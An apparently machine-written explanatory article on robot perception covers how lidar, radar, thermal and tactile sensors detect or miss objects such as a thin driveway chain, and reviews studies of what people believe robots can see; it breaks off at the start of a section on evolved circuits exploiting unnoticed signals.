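# Interpreting what a robot perceives when its senses differ from ours

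## What a robot senses and what it means to say that it perceives

Robot perception is the process of turning sensor readings into something a robot can act on, such as a map of free space or a decision to brake. Some sensors resemble human senses, but others have no human counterpart, such as lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Learned software then sorts the readings, partly into categories that people chose and partly into groupings that emerged in training. Anyone who has to trust, repair or investigate a robot wants to know what it detected and what it missed. Looking at the same scene is not enough to find out, because human eyes cannot detect everything the sensors do, and people who have to guess tend to assume that the robot's senses are like their own.

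A person and a car's sensors detect a chain across a driveway differently. Suppose a chain 1 cm thick hangs between two posts, and a car 30 m away is approaching at 10 m/s, which leaves 3 seconds. A person in the car sees a thin line and two posts and concludes that the driveway is closed. A camera records a row of pixels slightly darker than the rows above and below. A lidar may return a few stray points from the chain, or none. A radar receives an echo that may be too weak, or too close to the echoes from the posts, to register as a separate object. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) lists chains among the barriers that the company's driverless cars had hit.

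### What each sensor measures

At 30 m the chain covers about a fiftieth of a degree, which is close to the finest detail that normal eyesight resolves, though the eye picks out a long line more easily than a dot of the same width. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree view, each pixel covers about 1.6 cm at that distance, so the chain fills a little over half the height of one pixel row and blends with whatever lies behind it. The line is faint, but it runs across a hundred or more pixels, which helps the camera detect it. *Fast, Accurate Thin-Structure Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that uses the length of such lines to find wires, cables and branches, which cause trouble for lidar, sonar and even stereo cameras. It traces their edges through video and reconstructs them in 3D.

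A lidar sensor fires a short infrared pulse in a known direction and measures the time Δt until the echo returns. The light covers the distance twice, so the range is r = cΔt/2, where c is the speed of light. For an object 30 m away, Δt is 200 nanoseconds. The scanning mechanism supplies the beam's two angles, which together with the range fix one position in space. A full sweep yields a set of these positions, called a point cloud.

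A lidar measures nothing between the directions in which it fires. The spacing varies by model. *Mapping and Localization Using LiDAR Fiducial Markers* (2025) gives 0.4 degrees horizontally and 0.33 degrees vertically for one Velodyne sensor, while *Perception Simplex* (2022) uses a horizontal step of 0.136 degrees. At a round figure of 0.2 degrees, neighbouring beams are about 10 cm apart at 30 m. A straight, level chain 1 cm thick meets a row of beams at that distance only if it hangs at the right height, which is roughly a one in ten chance. If the beams were infinitely thin, one would be certain to hit the chain only once the car was within 2.9 m, but a car moving at 10 m/s needs about 8 m to stop under hard braking.

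In practice, this is a little less clear-cut. A chain sags, so it crosses several rows of beams and may return a point or two at each crossing. A beam also widens as it travels, and a chain that covers part of it sends back part of the light while the rest carries on to the garage door. The result is a scatter of weak points that doesn't look like a line. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) states that an obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, and puts the necessary width at 17 cm at its sensor's limit of 75 m. A thin sheet edge-on to the beam doesn't meet this condition at any range. The density of points falls with the square of the distance, as *PRI-Net* (2026) notes, so a surface twice as far away gets a quarter of the points. *Can you see me now?* (2024) simulated lidars with 32, 64 and 128 rows of beams. The number of rows made little difference to obstacle detection at close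 range, but with 32 rows detection fell off rapidly as distance grew.

Radar sends out radio waves. Current robot and car sensors mostly use frequencies between 76 and 81 GHz, according to *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026). At 77 GHz the wavelength λ is 3.9 mm. An object approaching at speed v shifts the frequency of its echo by 2v/λ, the Doppler shift, which is about 5.1 kHz at 10 m/s. This is a tiny fraction of 77 GHz, and the sensor does not measure it directly. Within one short burst, or chirp, the shift is negligible, according to *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026). The radar therefore sends many chirps in quick succession and compares the phase of the echo from one to the next. If the chirps are 50 microseconds apart, an object approaching at 10 m/s moves half a millimetre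 closer between them, which shortens the round trip by a millimetre and changes the phase by about a quarter of a cycle.

Radar's great strength is that it measures speed directly, but this hardly helps it pick out the chain, because the posts, the kerb and the chain all approach the car at nearly the same speed. To a stationary radar, all such objects appear at zero Doppler, where *CalTag* (2024) reports heavy clutter. Driving forward shifts their Doppler but leaves them just as crowded together. Direction doesn't help much either, because angular resolution depends mainly on the width of the antenna array, as *RaMOD* (2026) states. By the usual rule of thumb (wavelength divided by width), an array 10 cm across resolves about 2 degrees, or more than a metre at 30 m, so a post and the first metre of chain can merge into one echo. Sonar also struggles with thin objects, since a small surface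 reflects little sound. *Saranga* (2026) reports that a palm-sized drone navigating by ultrasound succeeded in 17 of 21 trials (80.95%) among seven thin obstacles 2 to 6 cm wide, using a trained network and physical measures against noise.

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, commonly at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. A person stands out against a cold wall even in complete darkness, but a chain that has hung outdoors all night may barely show because it is about as warm as everything around it.

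Each pixel in an event camera independently sends a signal whenever the logarithm of its brightness has changed by more than a fixed threshold since its last signal. The signals are timed to about a microsecond, and the camera produces no frames. In steady light, a stationary camera facing a stationary chain sends almost nothing. When the car moves, the chain slides down the image and triggers signals along its whole length.

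What a robot senses depends as much on materials as on geometry. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* assumes that every beam that strikes a solid obstacle returns a recordable echo. Windows violate this assumption because most of the pulse passes through the glass and comes back from the room behind it, or reflects off the glass as it would off a mirror, so the lidar records the distance to something other than the window. The same window is opaque to a thermal camera, which measures the temperature of the pane and can't detect a person standing behind it. Smoke scatters visible light and lidar pulses but lets much of the thermal infrared through, and it hardly affects radar, whose waves are thousands of times longer than the smoke particles are wide.

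Touch can also measure things that a camera cannot. *T-Tac* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a thin film for a robot's gripper that tells materials apart by a pulse of heat. People do something similar when they touch a metal railing and a wooden one at the same temperature. The metal feels colder because it draws heat out of the hand faster. The film's heater, 2 cm square, warms the point of contact for 3 seconds while a second film, whose electrical resistance falls as it warms, tracks the temperature as it rises and falls over 10 seconds. In a simulation with a slightly shorter pulse, starting at 25 °C, the contact surface reached about 41 °C against wood and 25.3 °C against copper.

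Li and colleagues then pressed the sensor against small cubes of 12 materials, 30 times each, and trained a classifier on the 360 recordings. It identified the right material in 92.69% of test cases on average. Its most prominent confusions were between copper and iron and between nickel and zinc. All the cubes were tested under identical conditions, and the trials with the sensor on a gripper were only illustrative, so the result is not yet strong evidence that the system could identify the material of a wet or curved object in a kitchen.

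### From readings to categories and actions

None of these readings is yet a perception of a chain, a window or a piece of copper. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "sensing" only for this stage, the hardware and low-level signal processing that digitize the surroundings before any understanding of what is there.

In a typical driving system, the next step discards most of the data. Radar software keeps an echo only if it is sufficiently stronger than its neighbours, then groups the remaining echoes into clusters. Lidar software often deletes points that belong to the road, along with isolated points that look like noise. A chain that returned three points can disappear here, before the system has tried to recognize anything. A neural network then transforms the remaining data, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers. Each list is a representation of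 the input at one stage of processing. The network uses the last representation to compute the output it was trained to produce, such as boxes labelled "car" or "pedestrian", or a grid that marks each patch of ground as free or occupied. A planner turns this output into steering and braking. Some newer robots use a single network to turn camera images into motor commands, without producing a labelled list of objects in between.

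The sentence "the robot perceives the chain" can therefore mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The robot has *registered* the chain if the chain changes the sensor readings. A single displaced lidar point is enough, even if later processing discards it.

The chain is *encoded* if an investigator could tell from the software's internal state that the chain is there. A pattern of numbers that reliably accompanies chains is enough, even if the software has no label for them and its output list contains only cars and pedestrians.

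The robot has *used* the chain if the chain changes what the robot does. We can test this by removing the chain, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the car still brakes.

A robot can perceive something in one of these senses but not in another. A car can register a chain in its camera image and lose it in the next stage of processing. It can also encode the chain and drive on because the planner doesn't use that part of the representation. Or it can brake in front of the chain without having used it, if the posts alone made the software treat the driveway as closed. The posts can also mislead an investigator about the second sense. Chains usually hang between posts, so the investigator may recover "chain" from the internal state when the readings contained only posts. Use does imply registration, because the chain can affect the brakes only through the sensors, unless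 it physically stops the car.

### The limit that the readings set

If two situations produce the same distribution of sensor readings, a robot cannot use those readings to tell them apart, however good its software is.

We compare distributions of readings because sensors are noisy, and the same driveway never gives exactly the same scan twice. Let x stand for everything the sensors have delivered up to the moment of decision, and let A and B be the two situations, say an open driveway and a closed one. If every possible x is exactly as probable under A as under B, then any output f(x) that the software computes also has the same distribution under both, because x is the software's only information about the situation. This holds whether f is a simple threshold or an enormous network, and even if it adds random choices of its own.

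Exact equality is rare, but the statement can be extended to distributions that differ. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to any set of readings, so that d is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If both situations are equally likely beforehand, the best possible rate of correct answers is 1/2 + d/2. For the lidar at 30 m, with a straight chain, thin beams and no posts, about nine in ten scans of the closed driveway match scans of an open one, so d is just under 0.1. The best possible software would then be right about 55% of the time on a single scan.

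The limit applies to the whole of x, which people who invoke it sometimes forget. If x also includes the camera's data, the car may be able to tell A from B immediately. Rolling forward may also help, because the beams then fall at new heights. The car can still behave well when it can't tell them apart. If it creeps up every unfamiliar driveway, it will stop in time for a chain that it has not registered, but it will creep just as slowly where there is no chain.

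A robot may fail to tell two situations apart even when its sensor readings differ, because its software can discard the difference. A program that outputs "clear" for every input discards all differences. Software can also lose only some of them, as tests of T-Tac show. Li and colleagues fed the same 10-second recordings to three versions of their classifier. It reached 86.78% with features that a neural network had learned from the temperature curve, 91.56% with hand-designed thermal features, and 92.69% with both. Since the recordings were the same, the weakest version was missing distinctions that they supported.

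If a robot confuses two materials, that does not show that its sensor failed to separate them. In the T-Tac simulation, nickel and zinc warmed to within a hundredth of a degree of each other but cooled at different rates, with time constants of 2.45 and 2.04 seconds. Copper and iron differed more clearly in both temperature and cooling rate. The confusions in the experiment may come from noise that hides these differences or from a classifier that uses them poorly, and the cause cannot be determined from an accuracy figure alone. A sensor's data sheet can prove that a robot cannot detect something, but showing that the robot perceives something, in the sense of encoding or using it, requires examining its software or behaviour.

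### Umwelt, and the question of experience

Biologists faced a version of this problem with animals. Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) held that each creature lives in its own umwelt, the part of its surroundings that its senses and actions make available to it. His best-known example is the tick, which Ziemke and Sharkey (2001) describe in *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals*. The tick hangs on a branch until it detects butyric acid from a mammal's skin, then lets go. The touch of hair makes it crawl, and warmth makes it bore into the skin. The tick responds to only these three of the many signals a mammal gives off, and it doesn't need anything like the concept "mammal" to connect them.

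Soma and Herstad (2018), in *Turning Away from an Anthropocentric View on Robotics*, drew up the same kind of inventory for Roberto, a robotic lawnmower in a private garden, and counted five perceptual cues. Roberto detects a nearby boundary wire, follows a guide wire when it needs its charging station, and stops its blades when someone lifts it. It cannot detect objects at a distance, so it drives until it bumps into something, then halts and turns away. A tree and a garden chair are therefore the same kind of thing to it, which Soma and Herstad call a "crash-object". Apples that fall on the lawn in late summer are too slight to trigger the crash sensor, so the mower runs over them, its blades jam, and a person has to free it.

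The inventory explains the failure well and would have predicted it. But it is based on one mower in one garden, and the mower is an easy case because its cues follow from its parts and simple rules. Nobody can list a car's cues by reading its lidar specifications, because a trained network determines which of the millions of possible patterns in a point cloud matter.

*Does a robot have an Umwelt?* (Emmeche, 2001) sets out both sides of the dispute over whether a machine really has an umwelt. The case in favour starts from Uexküll's account, in which perception guides action and action changes what the creature perceives next. If such a circuit is enough, even simple machines have an umwelt. The "tortoises" that Grey Walter built around 1950 had a light cell, a touch switch and two motors, and they explored, avoided obstacles and returned to a lit hutch to recharge. Opponents argue that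 such a circuit amounts to an umwelt only in something that is already a subject, and that only living things are subjects. Defenders of the robot reply that this assumes the conclusion. Emmeche grants that the reply is fair "in a sense", but objects that the defenders' argument would also attribute an umwelt to the flywheel governor of a steam engine.

Emmeche then asks how anyone could know whether a robot has experiences. People infer experience in a dog partly by analogy with themselves, and biology supports the inference because dog and human brains share an evolutionary origin. A robot's circuits do not share that origin. This is a good reason not to infer experience from a robot's behaviour, but a weaker reason to conclude that the robot has none. Emmeche leans towards the view that robots lack experience, though he leaves some room for a machine made of other materials and organized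 differently to have it.

Ziemke and Sharkey reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They concede that robots which learn are unlike the clockwork Uexküll had in mind, because the robots' responses depend on their own history and their designers do not fully determine which signals they come to rely on. But they point to a robot that steers towards the song of a male cricket. A female cricket does this to mate, but the robot has no purpose of its own in doing it, so they argue that its behaviour has meaning only for the people watching. Soma and Herstad, who make the most practical use of the idea, say explicitly that robots "are not subjects" and that they use words like "perceive" as metaphors.

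Much of the disagreement is about what the word "umwelt" includes. Emmeche defines an umwelt as a world that its owner experiences, and so does Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, who stresses that such worlds are private to each subject. Roberto's inventory lists only which differences in the garden reach the machine and alter its course, so it would be just as accurate if the lawnmower experienced nothing.

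The philosopher Thomas Nagel posed the classic question about subjective experience when he asked what it is like to be a bat. Emmeche uses the bat's sonar to argue that science can give a functional picture of the bat's world, but that this picture remains a model inside the human world. Experiments and measurements can settle, at least in part, what information a robot has and what it does with it. Even a complete answer would leave open Nagel's question of what the robot's experience is like, if it has any. "Umwelt" is useful for robots in the narrower sense of the part of the world that their sensors and actions make available.

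### Missing sensors and missing categories

In the case of Roberto and the apples, the mower has no sensor that detects the apples. No change to its software could help as long as the apples don't affect its readings. Many other failures look the same from outside but have a different cause.

A passenger might see a chain on a screen showing the car's camera image, while the car's software, working from the same pixels, reports nothing. The software has no category for the chain. Its training pictures had labels for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and everything else counted as background, so training rewarded the network for giving the same answer whether or not a chain was there. A sharper camera would only add more pixels that the network treats as background.

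Asking the passenger to point out the chain in the recorded image is a useful test, but it is conclusive only if the passenger finds it. In that case, the sensor recorded the chain and the fault is in later processing. If the passenger can't find it, the sensor may still have recorded it, because software can detect regularities in an image that people overlook, and few people can read a raw radar echo at all.

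Conversely, a network can sort its input into categories for which people have no word. Soma and Herstad remark that whether a chair belongs in the kitchen or the garden is a human distinction, irrelevant to the robot that bumps into it, and they conclude that it is useless to have such robots classify objects by human categories. This goes too far for a machine that works among people, since a lawnmower ought to tell a foot from a tree root whether or not anything in its body favours the distinction. But their observation is a sound warning to anyone who studies a robot by checking off a list of human categories, because that method can find only the categories already on the list. Ziemke and Sharkey noted in 2001 that the internal workings of a learning robot are far easier to observe than those of an animal, but that in many cases people who examine them closely still cannot tell what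 the signals mean.

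## Experiments on what people think robots can perceive

Most people who share a room or a road with a robot will never see its sensor readings or the numbers inside its network, so they guess what it has detected and act on the guess. A pedestrian might step aside for a delivery robot, for example, because she doubts that it has detected her. Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, call the difficulty of guessing correctly the perceptual belief problem. They use "perceptual belief" to mean what the robot knows or believes about its surroundings through its sensors.

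A robot acts on what it has detected, which may differ from what is there. If someone moves a cup while the robot's camera points elsewhere, the robot will reach for the old spot, and an observer can predict this only by knowing what the camera missed. Observers can use their own senses as a guide to what another person perceives, but this fails for a robot whose senses differ from theirs, and the robot's body does little to correct the error. Round eyes on a robot's face don't show how wide its camera's view is, and nothing on the outside shows whether its software can connect a sound with the object that made it.

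### The ball behind the curtain

Thellman and Ziemke ran four experiments with 155 participants in all. They adapted a task that developmental psychologists had used to test whether two-year-olds understand that someone can hold a false belief. Participants watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot with a face and two arms, standing in front of two lidded baskets. An experimenter put a ball in the basket on the viewer's left, pulled a curtain in front of the robot, and silently moved the ball to the basket on the right. The robot then had to point with one arm to answer a question about where the ball was.

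An eye tracker recorded where participants looked before the arm moved. A glance at the left arm meant that the participant thought the robot had missed the ball's move and would point to the old location, while a glance at the right arm meant that they expected the robot to know about the move. To check the measure, the experimenters first showed practice rounds in which the robot had a clear view of the ball. In the second round, 20 of the 22 anticipatory glances went to the correct arm.

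Thirty participants then saw the test with an opaque blackout curtain. Thirteen glanced at an arm in time, and 11 of the 13 looked left (p = 0.022). They apparently assumed that the curtain blocked the robot's view as it would their own. This assumption is a sensible default, but it would be wrong for a robot with radar, which passes through cloth.

Another 30 participants saw the same scene with a transparent shower curtain. If people credited robots with human eyesight, nearly all of them should have looked right. Only 6 of 10 did, and the other 4 looked left, a split indistinguishable from chance. The first experiment therefore supports half of the idea that people expect robots to see as they do, because participants gave the robot a human limitation but did not clearly give it the matching ability. They may have been unsure about its eyesight, or they may have reasoned that nobody pulls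 a curtain in front of a robot unless it hides something. Ten glances may also have been too few to reveal a real tendency. Thellman and Ziemke calculate that they would have needed at least 30 to detect a medium-sized effect.

The results of all four experiments come from small numbers of people. Only participants who made an anticipatory glance were counted. On average 38% did, ranging from 27% to 53% across trials, so a typical trial's result is based on about a dozen people. Those who looked at neither arm may have had no expectation, in which case the percentages overstate how firmly people in general hold these assumptions.

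The robot in the videos had no working vision and its pointing was staged, so no participant could be right or wrong about what it saw. With a working robot, the 11 people who looked left would have been right only if it couldn't detect things through the curtain. The experiment measures what people expect of a robot, which doesn't require the robot to perceive anything.

The second experiment used the opaque curtain again, but the baskets made distinctive sounds when the experimenter opened them and dropped the ball in. A person behind the curtain who had heard these sounds before could have worked out where the ball was. Eight of 30 participants made an anticipatory glance, all in the same direction, but the article contradicts itself about which direction. Its results section states that all eight looked at the left arm, which by the article's own definition means they thought the robot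 had *not* heard the move. It concludes in the next sentence, and again in the discussion, that participants thought the robot *had* heard it.

One of the two statements must be a mistake. It is more likely to be "left", because the conclusion is repeated, but the text does not confirm this. The direction matters because Thellman and Ziemke use this experiment as their main evidence that people's human-centred assumptions are strong. If the glances really went left, participants denied the robot an ability that any attentive person has. Until the contradiction is resolved, the second experiment is best left out of the argument.

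### Whether the robot's looks matter

All of these videos showed Pepper, so we can't tell from them how much depends on its humanlike body. Kopecka and Such (2025) varied the body in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, though they measured expected explanations, which are less direct evidence of what people think robots can sense. Each of 180 people in the UK saw a picture of one of three household robots and said what explanation they would expect from it for ten of its actions, such as switching on a light. The robots were Toyota's HSR, which scores 9.85 out of 100 on a published scale of human likeness, the small humanoid Nao (45.92), and the lifelike Nadine (96.95).

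Kopecka and Such sorted the 1,800 answers by whether they credited the robot with a mental capacity. They counted answers such as "It saw creases in the fabric" but not answers that mentioned the robot's programming. The share that credited the robot with a mental capacity was 64% for HSR, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The trend is weak (a rank correlation of 0.18), and the study was exploratory and tested many correlations without correcting for their number. The 64% for HSR is more striking, because HSR hardly resembles a person.

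For the perceptual belief problem, the wording of the answers matters more than the totals. References to the robot perceiving something did not increase reliably with human likeness, but machine language, such as "scanned" or mentions of triggered sensors, was most common for HSR. A plain body may help people remember that the robot uses sensors, but it won't necessarily help them work out what those sensors detect. Someone who writes that a robot "scanned" the room may still assume it detected whatever a person would have seen.

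People can also credit a robot with knowledge about more than objects. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf report an online survey, separate from the eye-tracking experiments, in which 155 participants watched a person trick a Pepper robot by moving a ball while the robot was looking away. Nineteen per cent explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it. Those participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later bargaining task, so what people think a robot knows can affect how they deal with it.

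### Watching the robot and reading about it

In their third experiment, Thellman and Ziemke let participants learn about the robot by watching it. The two groups from the first experiment each saw five trials. Behind the blackout curtain, the robot always pointed to the ball's new location, as if it could see through the cloth, while behind the transparent curtain it always pointed to the old location, as if it could not. The ball moved left to right in one trial and right to left in the next, so participants could not predict the robot's response by always expecting it to use the same arm.

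The share of correct predictions rose from 26% in the first trial to 64%, 73%, 75% and 69% in the next four, a statistically significant upward trend (p = 0.003). The 26% comes from rescoring the first experiment, in which 6 of 23 glances matched what the robot went on to do (2 of 13 in the opaque group and 4 of 10 in the transparent group).

Most of the gain came after a single observation. Participants began well below the 50% that guessing would give, because the videos had been staged to defeat the usual assumption. Dropping that assumption and guessing would have brought them to 50%, about halfway to their final level. They levelled off at around 70%, with no clear improvement from the second trial to the fifth. Participants could also predict correctly without any view about the robot's eyesight. One group needed only the rule "this robot always finds the ball", and the other needed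 only "this robot is always out of date". To find out whether participants had learned about the robot's senses, the experimenters would have had to change the scene, for instance by replacing the curtain with a wooden board.

The fourth experiment tested whether it helps to tell people in advance what the robot can perceive. One group of 32 read a sentence on the screen before each of three videos, and a second group of 33 read nothing. The sentence before the blackout-curtain video stated that the robot could see through things that people can't. Before the shower-curtain video it stated that the robot couldn't see through things that people can, and before the noisy-basket video that it could neither locate objects by sound nor see through opaque things. Informed participants predicted correctly in 24 of 38 glances (63%), and uninformed ones in 16 of 36 (44%). The difference was not significant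 (p = 0.106).

Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information might not help much, but their data also allow a more hopeful reading. A rough 95% interval for its effect on accuracy runs from 4 percentage points worse to 41 points better, so the messages could have been useless or very useful. For the blackout curtain alone, information raised accuracy by 42 points (p = 0.020). People's default assumption had been clearest there, so a correction had the most to change. But this was one of three comparisons, and its p-value narrowly misses the usual stricter threshold for three tests (0.017). The messages may also have been hard to believe. All three videos showed the same model of robot, yet participants read before the first that it could see through opaque things and before the third that it couldn't.

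A much larger experiment, on a different kind of belief, found that written notices had a detectable but very small effect. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, showed robot videos to 9,341 people in six countries. Half saw notices disclosing that the footage was computer-generated or that a human was controlling the robot remotely. The notices raised the share of correct answers by 1.5 percentage points (from 46.1%) on where the robot could do its task, and by 1.2 points (from 27.9%) on which tasks it could do. When the same people later watched videos without notices, the improvement was no longer detectable. A notice about remote control leaves viewers to infer what the robot can do unaided, whereas Thellman and Ziemke's sentences stated the relevant ability outright, so the small effect is more a reason to doubt hints than to doubt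 plain statements.

### Showing where the robot can look

A designer can mark a robot's limits on the robot or in the room instead of describing them in words. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026) tried this with Pepper's field of view in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*. Pepper's camera covers 54.4 degrees from side to side, while people see more than 180. At 1 m, the camera sees a strip about 1 m wide, so a robot facing the middle of a long table misses both ends. In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants expected a robot to hand over a cup that lay outside its view, and wanted an explanation when it failed.

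In the new experiment, 41 participants assembled a model aeroplane. Some of the parts and tools lay on a table in front of Pepper, and participants had to judge whether the robot could see each one. If they thought it could, they said they wanted the robot to hand it over. If not, they said they would fetch it themselves. Participants wore a headset that overlaid virtual objects on the real scene, which Wang and colleagues used to test four indicators against a baseline without any. To deepen the eye sockets, they moved the virtual eyeball back until the lines from its centre to the edges of the socket formed an angle of 54.4 degrees.

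| Indicator | What participants saw | Correct judgements | Mean confidence (out of 7) | Confidence of those who were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pepper as built | 66% | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Eye sockets | Eyes set deeper in the head | 85% | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Near-eye blocks | Small blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Extended blocks | Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Blocks at task | Blocks standing on the table | 95% | 5.9 | Not reported (one person) |

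The baseline of 66% is only slightly better than the roughly 63% that participants would have scored by assuming that Pepper saw the whole table. Of the four objects they had to judge, two were always in Pepper's view, one never was, and the experimenters moved the fourth out of view half of the time. The result fits the idea that people assume the robot has the same field of view as they do, though it doesn't prove that participants reasoned this way.

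The percentages also rest on few judgements. They are consistent with one judgement per person in each condition, or 27 of 41 correct without an indicator and 35 of 41 with the eye sockets. Each participant saw only one of the two indicators that reached the table, so those figures come from about 20 people each. The gap between 81% and 95% is four mistakes versus one, too small a difference to rank the two designs. But when a marker is placed where the objects are, people don't have to extend an angle at the robot's eyes across a metre of empty space. Having to do that may be why the small blocks beside the eyes hardly helped.

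Wang and colleagues meant the extended panels to look like walls that hide whatever lies behind them, but the panels failed to do this. This kind of headset can only add light to a scene, not block it, so the panels looked translucent and the objects behind them seemed to glow. The participants who made mistakes took the panels for beams coming from the robot's eyes and concluded that it could see the objects the panels were supposed to hide. Their average confidence was 6.5 out of 7. That average comes from only four people, but the misreading is clear from their written comments.

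Confidence did not differ between the five conditions, although accuracy ranged from 66% to 95%. In the condition without an indicator, participants who judged wrongly were nearly as confident as the group as a whole. Asking people whether they understand what a robot can see is therefore a poor check on whether they do. The experimenters never told participants whether their judgements were correct, so participants had no feedback that could have made them less confident.

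### Five weeks with a robot in a care centre

If people learn from watching a robot, those who work beside one for weeks should come to understand its senses. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants in a rehabilitation unit where a wheeled robot patrolled the patients' rooms day and night for five weeks. The robot carried a lidar, a thermal camera and a camera that also measures depth. It sent alerts to the staff's phones when it detected a person on the floor, a patient standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open.

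At intervals, the staff answered six multiple-choice questions about the robot and rated how sure they were of each answer. Two of the questions were about how it detects a standing person and how it detects a closed door. The options for the first included straight legs in the laser readings, warm bodies in the thermal image, and shoulders at a certain height. Nothing in the training or the daily routine revealed the answers, except to staff who pressed a button marked "explain me more" after an alert, so Gebellí and colleagues classed both topics as unlearnable for everyone else.

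On these topics, staff who had spent more hours logged in to the robot's app felt that they understood more (r = 0.30) but understood less (r = −0.40). When staff were grouped by time worked, those with at most a week's experience averaged 0.20 out of 1, the score expected from picking at random among five options, and those with at least a month averaged 0.17. That difference was far from significant, so the comparison gives no evidence that a month beside the robot taught people anything about how it senses. The negative correlation with logged-in hours surprised Gebellí and colleagues and needs a replication, because it rests on 67 questionnaires, many of them from the same people, and staff could be logged in to the app without paying attention to the robot.

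Participants in the Pepper experiment, by contrast, learned to predict the robot after one or two trials. Gebellí and colleagues attribute the care centre result to limited feedback, and the difference between the two settings supports them. Pepper pointed a few seconds after participants had formed an expectation, and its pointing was plainly right or wrong. In the care centre, an alert arrived with a picture of the scene, so the nurse who responded could tell whether it was justified. But when an alert about a standing patient was justified, the robot could have been responding to straight legs, a warm body or high shoulders. When the robot missed a patient, it sent no alert, so nobody learned of the failure unless they were in the room.

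Other results from the care centre show that the opportunity to learn isn't enough. Staff could observe some things directly, such as what the robot does after it reports a closed door. On these topics, felt understanding rose strongly with hours of use (r = 0.62), but actual understanding barely rose (r = 0.10, not significant). A single hands-on tutorial helped far more, raising actual understanding of the topics it covered from 0.13 to 0.42. People seem to learn from feedback when they are wondering about what it shows, which nurses busy with patients mostly weren't doing.

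The two studies also set different tasks, with Pepper's audience predicting an action and the care staff naming a mechanism. A nurse could learn exactly when the robot raises an alert and still choose the wrong sensor on the questionnaire. The eye-tracking experiments also did not record confidence, so we can't tell whether their participants overestimated their understanding too. Better feedback could plausibly explain much of the difference in results, but the comparison can't separate its effect from the studies' other differences. A direct test would ask care staff to predict whether the robot will raise an alert in a series of staged scenes, and tell only half of them the outcome after each scene.

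### What drivers think their cars can see

Drivers of partly automated cars get frequent feedback and have a strong reason to pay attention to it. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who had owned such a car for at least six months, 12 of whom drove Teslas. Nearly all of the interviewees had worked out theories of what the car "sees" and used them to decide when to take over.

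Some of the theories were about what kinds of object the car recognizes. One driver had seen his car swerve around a deer but drive straight over large boxes and potholes, and he attributed the difference to size. Another thought that his car would not "avoid anything that does not look like a cone". Other theories were about the sensors. One driver blamed poor performance in fog on the sensors' reliance on light. Another believed that the car extended his senses, because it could detect pedestrians who were hidden from him as he backed out of his driveway.

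These are reasonable guesses, but the drivers' evidence can't distinguish between different explanations. A car that drives over a box may have barely registered it, may have had no category for it, or may have encoded it well while the planner rated driving over it as safer than swerving. The driver learns only that the car didn't avoid the box. Even this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody can replay the same stretch of road without the box.

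The theories failed to explain "phantom braking", when a car brakes hard for no visible reason. One driver wondered whether an optical illusion made the front camera mistake the road for a hole. Another suspected the shadows of overpasses. Perry and Ammari set out to record such theories, not to test them, and most drivers could not test them either. Only one, who lived in California and had a legal right to her data, could supply her car's logs. Another pressed a button that sent the manufacturer a recording whenever the car mishandled the gravel road to his house. The car's handling eventually improved, but he never learned whether his reports had contributed.

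Software updates make the drivers' task harder still, since a correct theory of what the system can do may be wrong a few months later. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that drivers now learn what these systems can do largely by watching them fail during the first few drives. They propose structured first sessions in which users experience a robot's limits before they use it alone. The care-centre tutorial partly supports this idea, although it improved people's understanding only of the topics it explained.

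### Where the right answer comes from

Pagliarani and colleagues also propose a way to measure the perceptual belief problem over repeated use. Researchers would ask users to estimate a limit, such as how far away the robot can detect something, and subtract the tested value from the estimate. If a nurse thinks a robot notices a fallen person from 5 m and its tested range is 3 m, the discrepancy is +2 m. Researchers need to report overestimates and underestimates separately because they would cancel out in an average and they cause different harms. People who overestimate a robot's perception may step into its path, while those who underestimate it leave useful abilities unused.

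Only the first of the two numbers can come from the people in the study. The experiments described above took the second, where they had one, from different sources, and this limits what each can establish. For Pepper behind the curtain, it came from a script. In the care centre, it came from the people who knew how the robot had been built. For the drivers' theories, there was no second number. In the aeroplane experiment, it came from the geometry of the camera. The geometry reliably shows that a screw inside the 54.4 degrees can alter the image, so the robot can register it, but not whether the robot's software could tell the screw from the table. A participant who said that Pepper couldn't see the screw was therefore counted as wrong, even if no program on the robot could find one.

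These studies can show that people misjudge a robot, in which direction, and what helps them judge it more accurately, but not what the robot perceives, however many people agree. If all 16 drivers had blamed phantom braking on the shadows of overpasses, that would have been a good reason to drive the same car under the same overpass with and without a shadow and see whether it brakes.

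## Case reports of machines using signals people had not noticed

In several published cases, engineers discovered, by disconnecting parts or by accident, that their machine was responding to something they had never considered. Some of the clearest cases come from evolvable hardware, a field in which a search program arranges the parts of an electronic circuit. The program starts with a population of random circuits, scores each one on a task, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Because the program scores only how well each circuit performs the task, the final circuit can use any physical effect that raises its score, including effects an engineer would not have thought of.

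### A circuit that picked up radio waves

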